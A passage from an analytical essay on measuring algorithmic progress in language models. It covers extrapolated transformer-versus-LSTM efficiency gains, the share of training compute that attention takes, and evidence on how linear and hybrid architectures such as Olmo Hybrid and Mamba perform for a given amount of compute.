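The weakest point is how far the conclusion extrapolates from the experiments. In Epoch AI's review, Anson Ho notes that the LSTM runs in the first version stayed below 10^17 FLOP, and calls the step to 10^23 "heroically extrapolating". The fit used only results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, so the LSTM's slope came from less than a tenfold range of compute. The 2023 estimate extends that slope by about five orders of magnitude.

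Small errors in the slope have a very large effect over that distance. With the published exponents, the transformer's advantage widens by a factor of about 87 over five orders of magnitude. The factor would be about 30 if the LSTM's exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, and more than 300 if it were 0.062. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis in the revised paper, the extrapolated gain ranges from 485× to 35,860× when they anchor the curves at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17× to 2.16 million× when they don't.

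Exponents estimated from small models have also been wrong before. Later work traced the mistaken advice of Kaplan and colleagues partly to the small size of their models and to their not counting the parameters in the table that turns tokens into numbers. Gundlach and colleagues' smallest models consist almost entirely of such a table, since 50,257 tokens times a width of 32 makes 1.6 million parameters. At that size, the LSTMs and transformers have most of their parameters in common. Part of the widening gap between them could come from the table making up a smaller share of the larger transformers, and that effect would not continue indefinitely.

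Gundlach and colleagues may not have used the best LSTM available. Theirs was a plain LSTM with one layer, mostly with settings that a 2017 study had found for a model of about 10 million parameters. They also tested two layers, which did worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tried. But a single layer would be an odd choice for a run a hundred thousand times larger, and deeper LSTMs might scale better there. They didn't test the improved LSTMs researchers have published since 2018.

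The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned than the transformers. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that some undiscovered combination of settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. Better settings have narrowed a similar gap before. SGD, a simple optimiser, long seemed much worse than Adam for training transformers, until researchers found that it comes close with small batches and the right settings.

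Text length probably biases the result in both directions. Gundlach and colleagues trained the LSTMs by passing corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which limits how well a recurrent network can learn to use anything earlier, while the transformers could learn from all 128. But 128 tokens is very short, and a transformer's advantage in prediction is probably larger on long documents.

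Other evidence on the exponents is mixed. A 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers have a steeper curve than LSTMs. A 2022 study of translation found little difference between transformers and LSTM-transformer hybrids in how they improve with more data. Comparing a well-tuned deep LSTM with a transformer at 10^20 FLOP or more would settle the matter, but it would be expensive and have little commercial purpose.

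An LSTM run at 2023 scale is also somewhat hypothetical. Because an LSTM reads its training text one token at a time, it could take far longer to train than a transformer with the same FLOP budget, whatever its scaling exponent. The transformer's largest effect may have been to make very large training runs practical. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility and note that their estimate would miss it, because the effect would appear in the data as growth in physical compute.

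The transformer's advantage probably grew with scale. Transformers were already several times more efficient than LSTMs in models that a single graphics card can train, and the gap widened over the range that Gundlach and colleagues could measure. The total for 2023 is much less certain, and neither 500× nor 30,000× would be surprising. Scale dependence also can't explain everything. According to Epoch AI's review, capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is a likelier explanation for that improvement.

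### Spotting a gain that grows with scale

Researchers usually test a new architecture on small models first, where an advantage that grows with scale is smallest. In Gundlach and colleagues' runs, the transformer's lead was already large enough to notice at the bottom of the range, at 7.9×. A successor might not start with a lead, just as transformers didn't in the speech study, where LSTMs were more efficient at small scales.

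In an invented example, a new design has an exponent of 0.098, against 0.093 for the transformer, but needs twice as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP. It catches up only when the transformer's budget reaches about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly Grok 4's training compute, it is about 1.4× as efficient as the transformer. A researcher who tested it against a transformer trained with 10^20 FLOP would find that it needed nearly 60% more compute, and would probably drop it.

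Sanderson and colleagues looked for this pattern by training small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes. Three changes that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. The changes they expected to help only large models made the smaller model worse and made roughly no difference to the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither model showed a clear gain from this second group of changes.

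Their clearest historical example is multi-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache. Its inventor tested it in 2019, mainly on models so small that memory was hardly a concern, and the benefit became obvious only once models had grown. Measuring training loss on larger models would not have revealed much of the benefit either, because the technique mainly saves memory. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, puts its gain in training compute at 1×, meaning no gain.

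Gains can also shrink with scale. Epoch AI's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones. Forethought cites a paper which similarly found that filtering data helps when compute is scarce, but keeping all the data works better when there is enough compute. Small experiments therefore need equal caution whether they favour a new architecture or count against it.

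Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could take off, doubts that this is much of an obstacle. He argues that researchers can run a series of small experiments and extrapolate, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though only a few developers can afford frontier runs. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that a leading lab's "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, far more than most outside researchers can get and probably enough to reveal an advantage that grows with scale.

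Forethought adds that such an advantage becomes easier to notice as budgets grow. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100×, compared with 1,000× for a well-built one, and researchers would notice the gain without careful tuning. The same reasoning applies to a successor only if its exponent is better than the transformer's, because larger runs would not make a fixed saving of 1.3× or 1.5× any easier to notice.

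## How much training computation attention takes up

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length, but in most published training runs, most of the training happens on texts too short for this to matter much. Replacing attention would therefore save only a modest amount of computation in those runs, which weakens the best-known argument for linear models, that they should greatly reduce the computation needed for training.

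### Counting the operations

The 6N in the usual compute rule leaves out the work of matching tokens with one another. To compare the current token with one earlier token, a layer multiplies a query by a key, two lists of numbers as long as the network is wide, which takes 2 × width FLOP. Adding the earlier token's value to the weighted average takes another 2 × width. The first token of a text has nothing to look back at and the last has the whole text, so on average a token looks back over half the context. In each layer the forward pass therefore takes 2 × context × width FLOP per token. The backward pass takes twice as much, which gives:

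FLOP per token ≈ 6N + 6 × layers × context × width

This is the attention term from *CWM*, which leaves out the softmax because it takes negligible computation. Some papers use a coefficient of 12 instead of 6 because they don't account for each token attending only to itself and earlier tokens, so they report a larger share for attention.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the parameters account for 4.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token. With a context of 4,096 tokens, attention adds 3.2 × 10^9, or about 8%. With a context of 131,072 tokens, it adds 1.03 × 10^11, about 2.5 times as much as the parameters. The last column of the table gives the most a developer could gain by making three of every four attention layers linear, assuming the linear layers' own work on the sequence takes no computation.

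| Context (tokens) | Attention term relative to 6N | Largest speedup from a three-to-one hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 1.06× |
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 1.21× |
| 65,536 | 1.2 | 1.7× |
| 131,072 | 2.5 | 2.1× |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 3.5× |

The speedup can never reach 4×, however long the text, because the hybrid keeps a quarter of the attention.

Updating the state of a linear layer also takes computation beyond 6N. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the amount in Mamba. In the 7-billion-parameter example, with a state size of 128, the 24 linear layers add about 1.6% to 6N. That lowers the speedup at 4,096 tokens from 1.06× to 1.04× and hardly changes the speedup at 131,072. In the paper's own 1-billion-parameter design, a Mamba layer needs more of this extra computation than an attention layer when the text is shorter than about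 1,150 tokens.

The saving is larger for small models. Bae and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens with a context of 8,192. The transformer used 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP and the pure Mamba model used 3.7 × 10^20, or 18% less. A hybrid with two attention layers and eleven Mamba layers also used 3.7 × 10^20.

### How long the training texts are

Developers usually train on short contexts for most of the run and lengthen them near the end, because many documents are short and long contexts take more compute per token. Merrill and colleagues pretrained Olmo Hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens and later used 100 billion for long-context training, under 2% of the total.

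Suppose the 7-billion-parameter example followed that schedule, with 4,096 tokens of context in the main stage and 131,072 in the long one. The long stage would take about 5% of the compute, and a three-to-one hybrid would speed up the whole run by a factor of at most 1.08. If the main stage used 8,192 tokens instead, the maximum speedup would be a factor of 1.14.

A training stage with few tokens can still account for much of the attention compute if its texts are long enough. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a small model whose training context grew in six steps from about a thousand tokens to about a million. Of its 150 billion training tokens, 120 billion came at lengths of 16,384 or less, and only 5 billion at the full million. If the model had used full attention, those 5 billion tokens would have taken more than half of its attention compute. It had no full-attention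 layers; three-quarters of its layers were linear, and the rest attended only to a limited window of earlier tokens.

Some large runs don't fit the usual pattern. *CWM* reports that 5 trillion of its 13 trillion training tokens belonged to a later stage with contexts of up to 131,072 tokens, although only one layer in four could attend that far back. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, that depart further from the pattern. Training sequences started at 4,096 tokens and grew to 16,384, then 65,536, and finally a million. The smaller model used dense attention for the first trillion tokens, then switched to sparse attention when sequences reached 65,536 tokens and kept it for most of the run, so most of its training data apparently came in sequences at least that long.

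Those sequences contain many separate documents packed together, and each token attends only within its own document. A web page of 2,000 tokens therefore needs no more attention compute in a sequence of 65,536 tokens than in one of 4,096. An estimate of attention compute based on sequence length alone is too high, though probably by less than usual here, because DeepSeek deliberately collected long documents.

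DeepSeek could use this schedule partly because it had already reduced the compute that attention needs. That suggests other recipes use short contexts partly because long ones take more compute. If linear layers reduced that compute, developers might use the savings to train on longer texts and keep their compute budgets the same.

### Cheaper attention in the transformer itself

The worked example also overstates the advantage of hybrids because it compares them with a transformer that uses full attention in every layer, which many current transformers don't. In Olmo 3, the transformer that Merrill and colleagues used as their baseline, three-quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the last 4,096 tokens. Computation in these layers already grows in proportion to text length. Merrill and colleagues replaced these layers with Gated DeltaNet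 and kept the full attention layers.

If the 7-billion-parameter example had the same arrangement, replacing its window layers with linear layers that added no computation would speed up training at 131,072 tokens by only about 1.07×, compared with 2.1× against full attention. The same pattern appears at a smaller scale in Bae and colleagues' figures, where the transformer with mostly sliding windows took 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, almost as little as Mamba. The case for training with linear layers instead of sliding windows therefore depends mainly on what the model learns from each token.

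DeepSeek-V4 saves computation differently. Its smaller model alternates between two kinds of layer. One merges every 4 tokens into a single entry and reads only 512 selected entries, while the other merges every 128 tokens and reads all the merged entries. Both also read the last 128 tokens without merging them. The work in the second kind still grows with the square of text length, but it is much less than if the layer read every token separately.

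### Larger and sparser models

In a standard dense transformer, N is roughly 12 × layers × width². Dividing the attention term by 6N then leaves a simple ratio:

attention term / 6N ≈ context / (12 × width)

Kaplan and colleagues relied on this ratio being small when they left attention out of their estimates. At a fixed context length, making a model four times as wide cuts the ratio to a quarter. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a design study for a model of more than 100 billion parameters, rejected sparse attention because it would have saved a negligible amount of compute. At that size, with a context of 2,048 tokens, the feed-forward layers used the vast majority of the compute.

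Attention takes a larger share of computation in small models. *ForgeTrain* (2026) counts every operation in a model of 0.5 billion parameters and finds that attention takes 18.8% of the FLOP at 4,096 tokens. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) puts the share at 25% to 47% across its set of small models at the same length. That paper uses the factor of 12; with a factor of 6, the range would be about 14% to 31%. Researchers who test linear layers at these sizes therefore see a larger proportional saving per token than they would in a big dense model at the same context length.

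Mixture-of-experts designs raise attention's share again, because only the active parameters count towards 6N but every attention layer still runs on every token. The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model has 43 layers with a width of 4,096, and 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters are active for each token. With ordinary attention of that width and a context of 65,536 tokens, the attention term would be 89% of 6N, compared with 4% if all the parameters were active.

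Developers already design models to limit the computation attention takes up. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on a large sparse model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explains why the model has 64 attention heads while DeepSeek-V3 has 128. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Doubling them would have added 83% to the FLOP needed to run the model at a context of about 128,000 tokens, while lowering the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. This implies that the existing heads already account for roughly 83% of the total at that context length.

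### What estimates based on 6ND miss

For a typical dense model that trains mostly on short contexts, C = 6ND understates compute by perhaps 10%. That is a small error for a forecaster because, with training compute growing 5× a year, an 8% error corresponds to about two and a half weeks of growth.

The error would matter more if it changed over time. If the average context in the 7-billion-parameter example rose from 4,096 tokens to 65,536, the model's actual compute per token would double, but the 6ND estimate would stay the same. Analysts who used 6ND to estimate the compute trend would miss that doubling, and might attribute any benefit from the extra compute to algorithmic progress.

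The rule also gives a transformer and a hybrid the same compute whenever they have the same number of parameters and tokens. Merrill and colleagues use it in their comparison with other open models, and it gives 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP for both Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Their estimates of compute savings therefore include only the savings from needing fewer tokens to reach the same performance, not any difference in compute per token.

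When two models use attention in the same way, the choice of rule for counting training compute makes little difference. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* finds that its modified transformer has a compute advantage of 1.33× when attention is counted, and of 1.30× or 1.34× under two simpler rules that omit it. The choice would matter more in a comparison between full attention and linear layers at long context, because the omitted term is large for full attention and nearly absent for linear layers.

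### FLOP saved and time saved

Developers pay for chips by the hour, and an operation can take much more or less time depending on how well it suits the chip. *ForgeTrain* gives the example of normalisation, which uses almost no FLOP but takes measurable time because the chip spends most of that time moving data to and from memory.

A straightforward implementation of attention writes the score for every pair of tokens to the chip's main memory and then reads it back, which is slow. FlashAttention, an algorithm published in 2022, computes the scores in small blocks that fit in fast memory on the chip, so it never stores the full table. It produces the same result with no fewer FLOP, and repeats some work in the backward pass, but it is much faster because it moves less data. Older comparisons with unoptimised attention therefore exaggerate how much time a linear layer saves.

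Measured training times broadly agree with the formula. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained transformers on 10 billion tokens at several context lengths. A model with 259 million parameters took 27.9 GPU-hours at a context length of 512 tokens and 83.4 at about 32,000, so a context 64 times longer tripled the training time. Training time was fairly stable up to about 8,000 tokens and rose noticeably beyond that.

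Linear layers need good low-level code to turn saved FLOP into saved time. Bae and colleagues found that lower FLOP led almost directly to shorter training on eight H200 chips. Merrill and colleagues got a less clear-cut result on 128 H100s. Their first hybrid, with the same width and number of heads as the transformer Olmo 3, trained about 4% more slowly, though it also had 13% more parameters. After they removed two heads and narrowed the model to bring its size close to Olmo 3's, it trained about 2.5% faster than Olmo 3. They picked this version partly to match the transformer's speed, so the similar speed is not independent evidence of how fast hybrids are.

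*Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on a newer Moonshot AI model, gives an example of how much the code can affect efficiency. The model's linear layers process tokens in small blocks, and part of the calculation divides by the accumulated decay. In the previous design, that division could produce numbers too large for the chip's fast low-precision format, so some blocks had to use a slower method. Limiting how strongly the state can decay fixed this, allowing all the blocks to run on the chip's matrix-multiplication units. According to Diogenes, hardware utilisation improved by an order of magnitude with no change to the algorithm.

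A gap that large could determine whether a hybrid saves any training time. In the 7-billion-parameter example at 4,096 tokens, the linear layers' state updates add 1.6% to the FLOP. If they ran at a tenth of the other operations' efficiency, they would add as much time as a 16% increase in FLOP at that efficiency, and the hybrid would train about 10% more slowly than the transformer.

### Training on million-token episodes

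The saving would be much larger if training moved to very long sequences, as it could with reinforcement learning for AI agents. An agent that works on a software project for hours may read and write a million tokens in one episode. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model that Moonshot AI trained partly with reinforcement learning. The model has a million-token context window and 104 billion active parameters.

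At a million tokens, the attention term in the 7-billion-parameter example is about 20 times 6N. If a tenth of the training tokens came from sequences of that length and the rest from sequences of 4,096, a three-to-one hybrid would halve the compute for the whole run. For a dense model four times as wide, the attention term at a million tokens would be only about five times 6N, so a larger share of the training tokens would have to come from million-token sequences to get the same saving.

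Common rules for counting training compute would miss this shift. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 6N FLOP per token for pretraining and 8N for reinforcement learning without a reference model (2N to generate each token and 6N to learn from it). Neither figure includes attention over the context. In the example, a stage of million-token episodes would appear to take a tenth of pretraining compute but would actually take almost twice pretraining compute.

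The effect on training time could be even greater, because generating the episodes also takes time. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) calculates that at a million tokens of context, attention takes up 94% to 99% of the time spent generating each token in models with full attention.

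## How well linear and hybrid models learn for a given amount of compute

Linear layers save little compute per token at the text lengths used in most training runs, so their effect on training trends depends mainly on how much a model learns from each token. Hybrids of linear and attention layers have largely replaced purely linear models, because attention and the fixed-size memory of linear layers fail at different tasks.

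### What a fixed-size memory loses

Suppose a short program begins with a list of random bits and ends with an instruction to output the 37th. A linear model processes the list before it reaches that instruction, so it has to store every bit, and a long enough list will exceed the capacity of any fixed-size state.

Merrill and colleagues trained three small models on this task: a transformer, a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid of the two. With 32 bits, all three were always right. With 128 bits, the hybrid was still always right and the transformer was right 96% of the time, but the Gated DeltaNet model was right only 68% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

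Predicting ordinary text requires this kind of recall whenever a name or a figure comes up again, but much of the problem doesn't show up in the average loss. Bae and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model with 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP each. Mamba had the lower loss, 2.736 against 2.750. After fine-tuning on TriviaQA, a question-answering test, Mamba scored 36.5 and the transformer scored 51.9. Mamba was also much worse at summarising government reports, though slightly better on SQuAD, another question-answering test. Their hybrid of attention and Mamba layers scored 51.7 on TriviaQA.

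The newest linear layers have the same weakness. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a relative of Gated DeltaNet in which each channel of the state decays at its own rate. The attention layers in a three-to-one hybrid made almost no difference on nine common benchmarks, where the purely linear model averaged 54.1% and the hybrid 53.9%. But on FDA, a test of finding facts in documents, the linear model scored 30.4% and the hybrid 64.8%.

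Hybrids were an early answer to this problem. Merrill and colleagues cite the Mamba-2 hybrid that Waleffe and colleagues built in 2024 as evidence that such models copy well in practice. Hybrids can also retrieve information better than transformers when a text is longer than those they trained on. When Bae and colleagues hid a seven-digit number in a long text, the transformer's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond its training length of about 8,000 tokens, while the hybrids kept finding the number up to about 1.5 times that length.

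### Keeping track of changing states

Attention has trouble tracking the ball in a shell game, where someone hides a ball under one of several cups and then swaps the cups around. The ball's final position depends on every swap and on their order. A recurrent layer can update its record of where the ball is after each swap. An attention layer processes all the swaps at once and takes a weighted average, which is a poor way to combine steps whose order matters. A network of attention layers could apply one swap per layer, but it would then need another layer for each additional swap.

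Merrill and colleagues tested the models on short programs that repeatedly update five variables by swapping their values. The transformer was right 51% of the time after four updates and no better than chance, about 20%, after sixteen. The Gated DeltaNet model and the hybrid were always right, even after 128.

In circuit complexity terms, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, those that circuits of constant depth can solve. Tracking five objects through arbitrary swaps is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class in which circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as complexity theorists conjecture, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the objects through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps.

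Many linear models can't track a long series of swaps either. S4 and Mamba also fall within TC⁰, and Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-2 did no better than random guessing on simple arithmetic tasks that Mamba-3, with its rotating state, solved almost perfectly. Whether Gated DeltaNet can track swaps depends on the maximum strength of its updates. If the state holds two numbers and the key picks out the difference between them, a delta-rule update with strength 1 erases the difference, so both numbers become their average. An update with strength 2 reverses the difference, which swaps the numbers. The original Gated DeltaNet allows strengths only up to 1, while Olmo Hybrid allows them up to 2. When Merrill and colleagues restricted their linear model to the original range, its accuracy after 64 swaps fell from 100% to 21%.

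A hybrid can also solve problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In one, a program shuffles five pointers to positions in a long list of bits, and the model has to give the bit that the first pointer ends up selecting. The linear layers can keep track of the pointers, and the attention layers can look up the bit. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can do this for inputs of any length and that a purely linear model can't. The proof that a transformer can't do it either assumes the same conjecture about NC¹. With 128 swaps and 128 bits, their hybrid was right every time, while the linear model was right 64% of the time and the transformer 54%.

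Training may not find a solution even when a network can provably represent it. Siems and colleagues proved that a single layer of their modified KDA can track a difficult family of rearrangements of five objects. The model failed to learn this with standard training from a random start, and they succeeded only by initialising a smaller model close to the solution they had worked out by hand.

### A near-matched pair at 7 billion parameters

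Comparing most released models doesn't show whether any of this helps with ordinary text, because their developers used different data. The comparison between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 comes closest to a controlled test at a useful scale. Apart from the linear layers, Merrill and colleagues made only small changes to the Olmo 3 recipe. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and the transformer 6.8 billion, and both trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

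The hybrid reached Olmo 3's final loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, so the transformer needed about 1.5 times as many. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, a factor of almost 2. On six other benchmarks the saving ranged from 19% to 58%. The 35% figure is the best one to use in a forecast based on loss, because the benchmark savings vary so much with the choice of test.

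The scores after pretraining were mixed:

| Benchmark or group | Olmo 3, pretrained | Olmo Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, final base model | Olmo Hybrid, final base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
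| LBPP (code) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was behind on both code measures, on general question answering and on DeepMind Mathematics. In the final base models it was behind only on LBPP and DeepMind Mathematics, by less than a point each. The weakness on code is odd, because code is the theory's main example of text that requires state tracking.

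The final columns are a less clean comparison than the first two because, for the later training stages, Merrill and colleagues also doubled the batch size and took both the data and the practice of merging two runs from the larger Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters. Their best-known long-context result also combines two changes, the hybrid architecture and a newer method of extending the context. On RULER, a set of retrieval and tracking tasks, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. With the extension method used for Olmo 3, the hybrid scored 76.9, so less than half of the 14-point gain came with the architecture alone. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored about 3 points lower than Olmo 3.

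Fine-tuning preserved the hybrid's advantage on knowledge tests but not on hard reasoning. After training on long worked solutions, the hybrid scored 80.5 on MMLU, compared with 74.9 for Olmo 3, but 66.2 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 69.6. After a later stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers, the hybrid scored 10.1 on the AIME and Olmo 3 scored 23.5. Merrill and colleagues had reused fine-tuning data designed for Olmo 3, and they suspect that rounding errors build up as the recurrent layers update their state. Both problems may be fixable, but for now a 1.5× saving in pretraining doesn't guarantee an equal gain in the finished model.

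Each kind of model was pretrained only once, so the comparison has no error bars. A gap this wide, over trillions of tokens and on several measures, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 35% saving is a rough estimate.

### The scaling study

To measure how the saving changes with scale, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and three-to-one hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. All three architectures had the same data, optimiser settings and evaluation. Merrill and colleagues measured each model after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 training tokens per parameter, which gave 35 measurements per architecture, and averaged the loss over eleven collections of held-out text. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to each architecture's results.

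When they let all five numbers in the formula vary, the uncertainty was too large to tell which ones differed between architectures. The data exponent β was 0.213 for the transformer (95% interval 0.15 to 0.30) and 0.219 for the hybrid (0.18 to 0.27). The intervals for the parameter exponent α also overlapped heavily. They therefore set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and fitted only the other three numbers. This gave a data coefficient B of 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with intervals that did not overlap.

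Because the exponent is so small, a coefficient 12% lower would let the hybrid reach the same loss with about 1.8 times fewer tokens if nothing else differed. But Merrill and colleagues based their reported savings on the first fit, with all five numbers free. They project token savings of 1.3× for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.7× at 7 billion and 1.9× at 70 billion.

These savings grow with the size of the model at a fixed loss, which is different from growing with the size of the training run. All are for reaching a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the small runs. A 1-billion-parameter transformer would need 777 billion tokens to get there, and a 70-billion-parameter one only 9 billion. Nobody would train so large a model on so little text, and doing so would take slightly less compute than training the smaller model. The savings are also very uncertain. The interval for the 70-billion-parameter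 model runs from 0.71× to 5.81×, and of the six sizes in the projection, only the 3-billion-parameter model has an interval that excludes 1×, or no saving.

Forecasts need the compute saving at each training budget when the budget is divided optimally between model size and training data for each architecture. At 10^22 FLOP, the free fit predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer. According to the transformer's fitted curve, it would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match the hybrid's loss. But the interval for the gap includes zero, running from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's. The intervals at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP, which are within the range of the experiments, exclude zero. Even these may be too narrow, because the five measurements of each model come from a single run and the statistical method treats them as independent.

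### Two fits that disagree about large runs

The two fits lead to opposite predictions as runs grow. In the free fit, the irreducible loss E is 1.60 for the hybrid and 1.65 for the transformer. If those values were right, the hybrid's compute saving would eventually become enormous, because no transformer could get below 1.65. With the exponents fixed, the order reverses, and E is 1.58 for the hybrid and 1.55 for the transformer. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the hybrid's apparent advantage in E was an artefact of the free fit. This weakens the evidence that the hybrid's savings keep growing, which came from the same fit.

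Taken literally, the fixed-exponent fit implies that the compute saving from hybrids shrinks with scale, from about 1.7× at 10^18 FLOP to 1.3× at 10^22 and none near 2 × 10^24. A slightly different set of coefficients in the paper puts the last point near 5 × 10^24. Frontier training runs passed both levels some time ago, so the fit implies no saving for them.

Neither fit used the 7-billion-parameter pair, so it can serve as a test of both. Given the two models' sizes and token counts, the fixed-exponent formula predicts almost the same loss for each, but the hybrid finished at 2.14 and the transformer at 2.17. The free fit's predictions were within 0.3% of both losses. The hybrid therefore still saved compute at 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the fixed-exponent fit probably underestimates its saving in large runs.

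The free fit was less accurate for a larger model. It predicted a loss of 2.05 for the Olmo 3 transformer with 32 billion parameters, but the actual loss was 2.02. The transformer did better than predicted, and the error is as large as the gap between the hybrid and the transformer at 7 billion parameters. There was no hybrid with 32 billion parameters to compare it with. The safest reading of Olmo Hybrid is that its compute saving was consistently around 1.5× over a wide range of compute, with no good evidence that the saving grows or shrinks beyond that range.

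### Why other comparisons find different gains

Bae and colleagues found a smaller benefit. When they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, the loss was 2.750 for the transformer with full attention, 2.741 for a transformer with mostly sliding-window layers and 2.735 for the hybrid. They then trained the last two models on more tokens, so that all three used the same number of FLOP. The loss fell to 2.724 for the sliding-window transformer and 2.716 for the hybrid.

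For the sliding-window transformer, 18% more compute lowered the loss by 0.017. At that rate, the transformer with full attention would need roughly 1.4 times as much compute to match the hybrid's loss, and the sliding-window transformer roughly 1.1 times as much. A version of the hybrid that runs attention and Mamba side by side within a layer had a slightly lower loss, 2.709.

| Comparison | Linear layer | Transformer baseline | Approximate saving |
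|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Gated DeltaNet | Mostly sliding windows | 1.5× |
| Bae and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Mamba-2 | Full attention | 1.4× |
| Bae and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | Mamba-2 | Mostly sliding windows | 1.1× |

The choice of baseline and the length of the text explain part of the difference. At a context of about 8,000 tokens, more than half of the hybrid's advantage over full attention came from using the saved FLOP to train on extra tokens. This gain would be smaller with shorter texts, and the 1.5× figure for Olmo Hybrid excludes it.

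Against sliding windows, the remaining difference probably comes from the linear layer. Merrill and colleagues tested Mamba-2 in place of Gated DeltaNet and measured how well the models predicted the answers to benchmark questions, in bits per byte (lower is better). At a nominal 760 million parameters, the Mamba-2 hybrid scored 0.732 and the transformer 0.747. At 1 billion, the Mamba-2 hybrid scored 0.698, worse than the transformer at 0.682 and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid at 0.669. In the runs by Bae and colleagues, the Mamba-2 hybrid's lead at equal tokens fell from 0.022 at 350 million parameters to 0.015 at 1 billion. These differences are small enough to be partly noise, but both studies provide weak evidence that the benefit of Mamba-2 fades as models grow.

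The benefit may also overlap with that of mixture-of-experts. When Bae and colleagues gave both architectures a mixture-of-experts design and trained them on the same number of tokens, the hybrid's lead shrank from 0.015 to 0.003. On a separate set of books, the transformer was slightly ahead. The hybrid was at some disadvantage in this test because it had fewer total parameters and used less compute. But most large models now use mixture-of-experts, so savings measured on dense models could overstate what developers would gain.

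The best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and training tokens also differs by architecture. Bae and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters at five compute budgets and found that Mamba does best with a larger model and fewer tokens than a transformer, with hybrids in between. Merrill and colleagues also found that hybrids favor larger models and fewer tokens than transformers. In their free fit, the best transformer at 10^22 FLOP has 13.5 billion parameters and trains on 124 billion tokens, while the best hybrid has 21.6 billion parameters and trains on 77 billion tokens. Training both with the same number of tokens per parameter therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

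Linear and hybrid models might lose their advantage when developers deliberately train on far more text than is best for the training budget alone. Siems and colleagues report that Beck and colleagues (2026) found transformers overtaking xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, as the number of tokens per parameter rises. Siems and colleagues saw no such crossover for KDA, which beat a transformer at every scale they tried, though its lead seemed to shrink slightly in small models trained on a lot of text. The Olmo pair is reassuring because both models had roughly 800 tokens per parameter and the hybrid still came out ahead.

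KDA is also the linear layer in Kimi Linear, a hybrid from Moonshot AI with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison of open models, Kimi Linear scores 68.5 in mathematics and Olmo Hybrid scores 55.1, although Kimi Linear used less than half as much training compute. Kimi Linear is slightly behind on code. The two models differ in training data and in the use of mixture-of-experts, so the comparison is very weak evidence of what the linear layers contributed.

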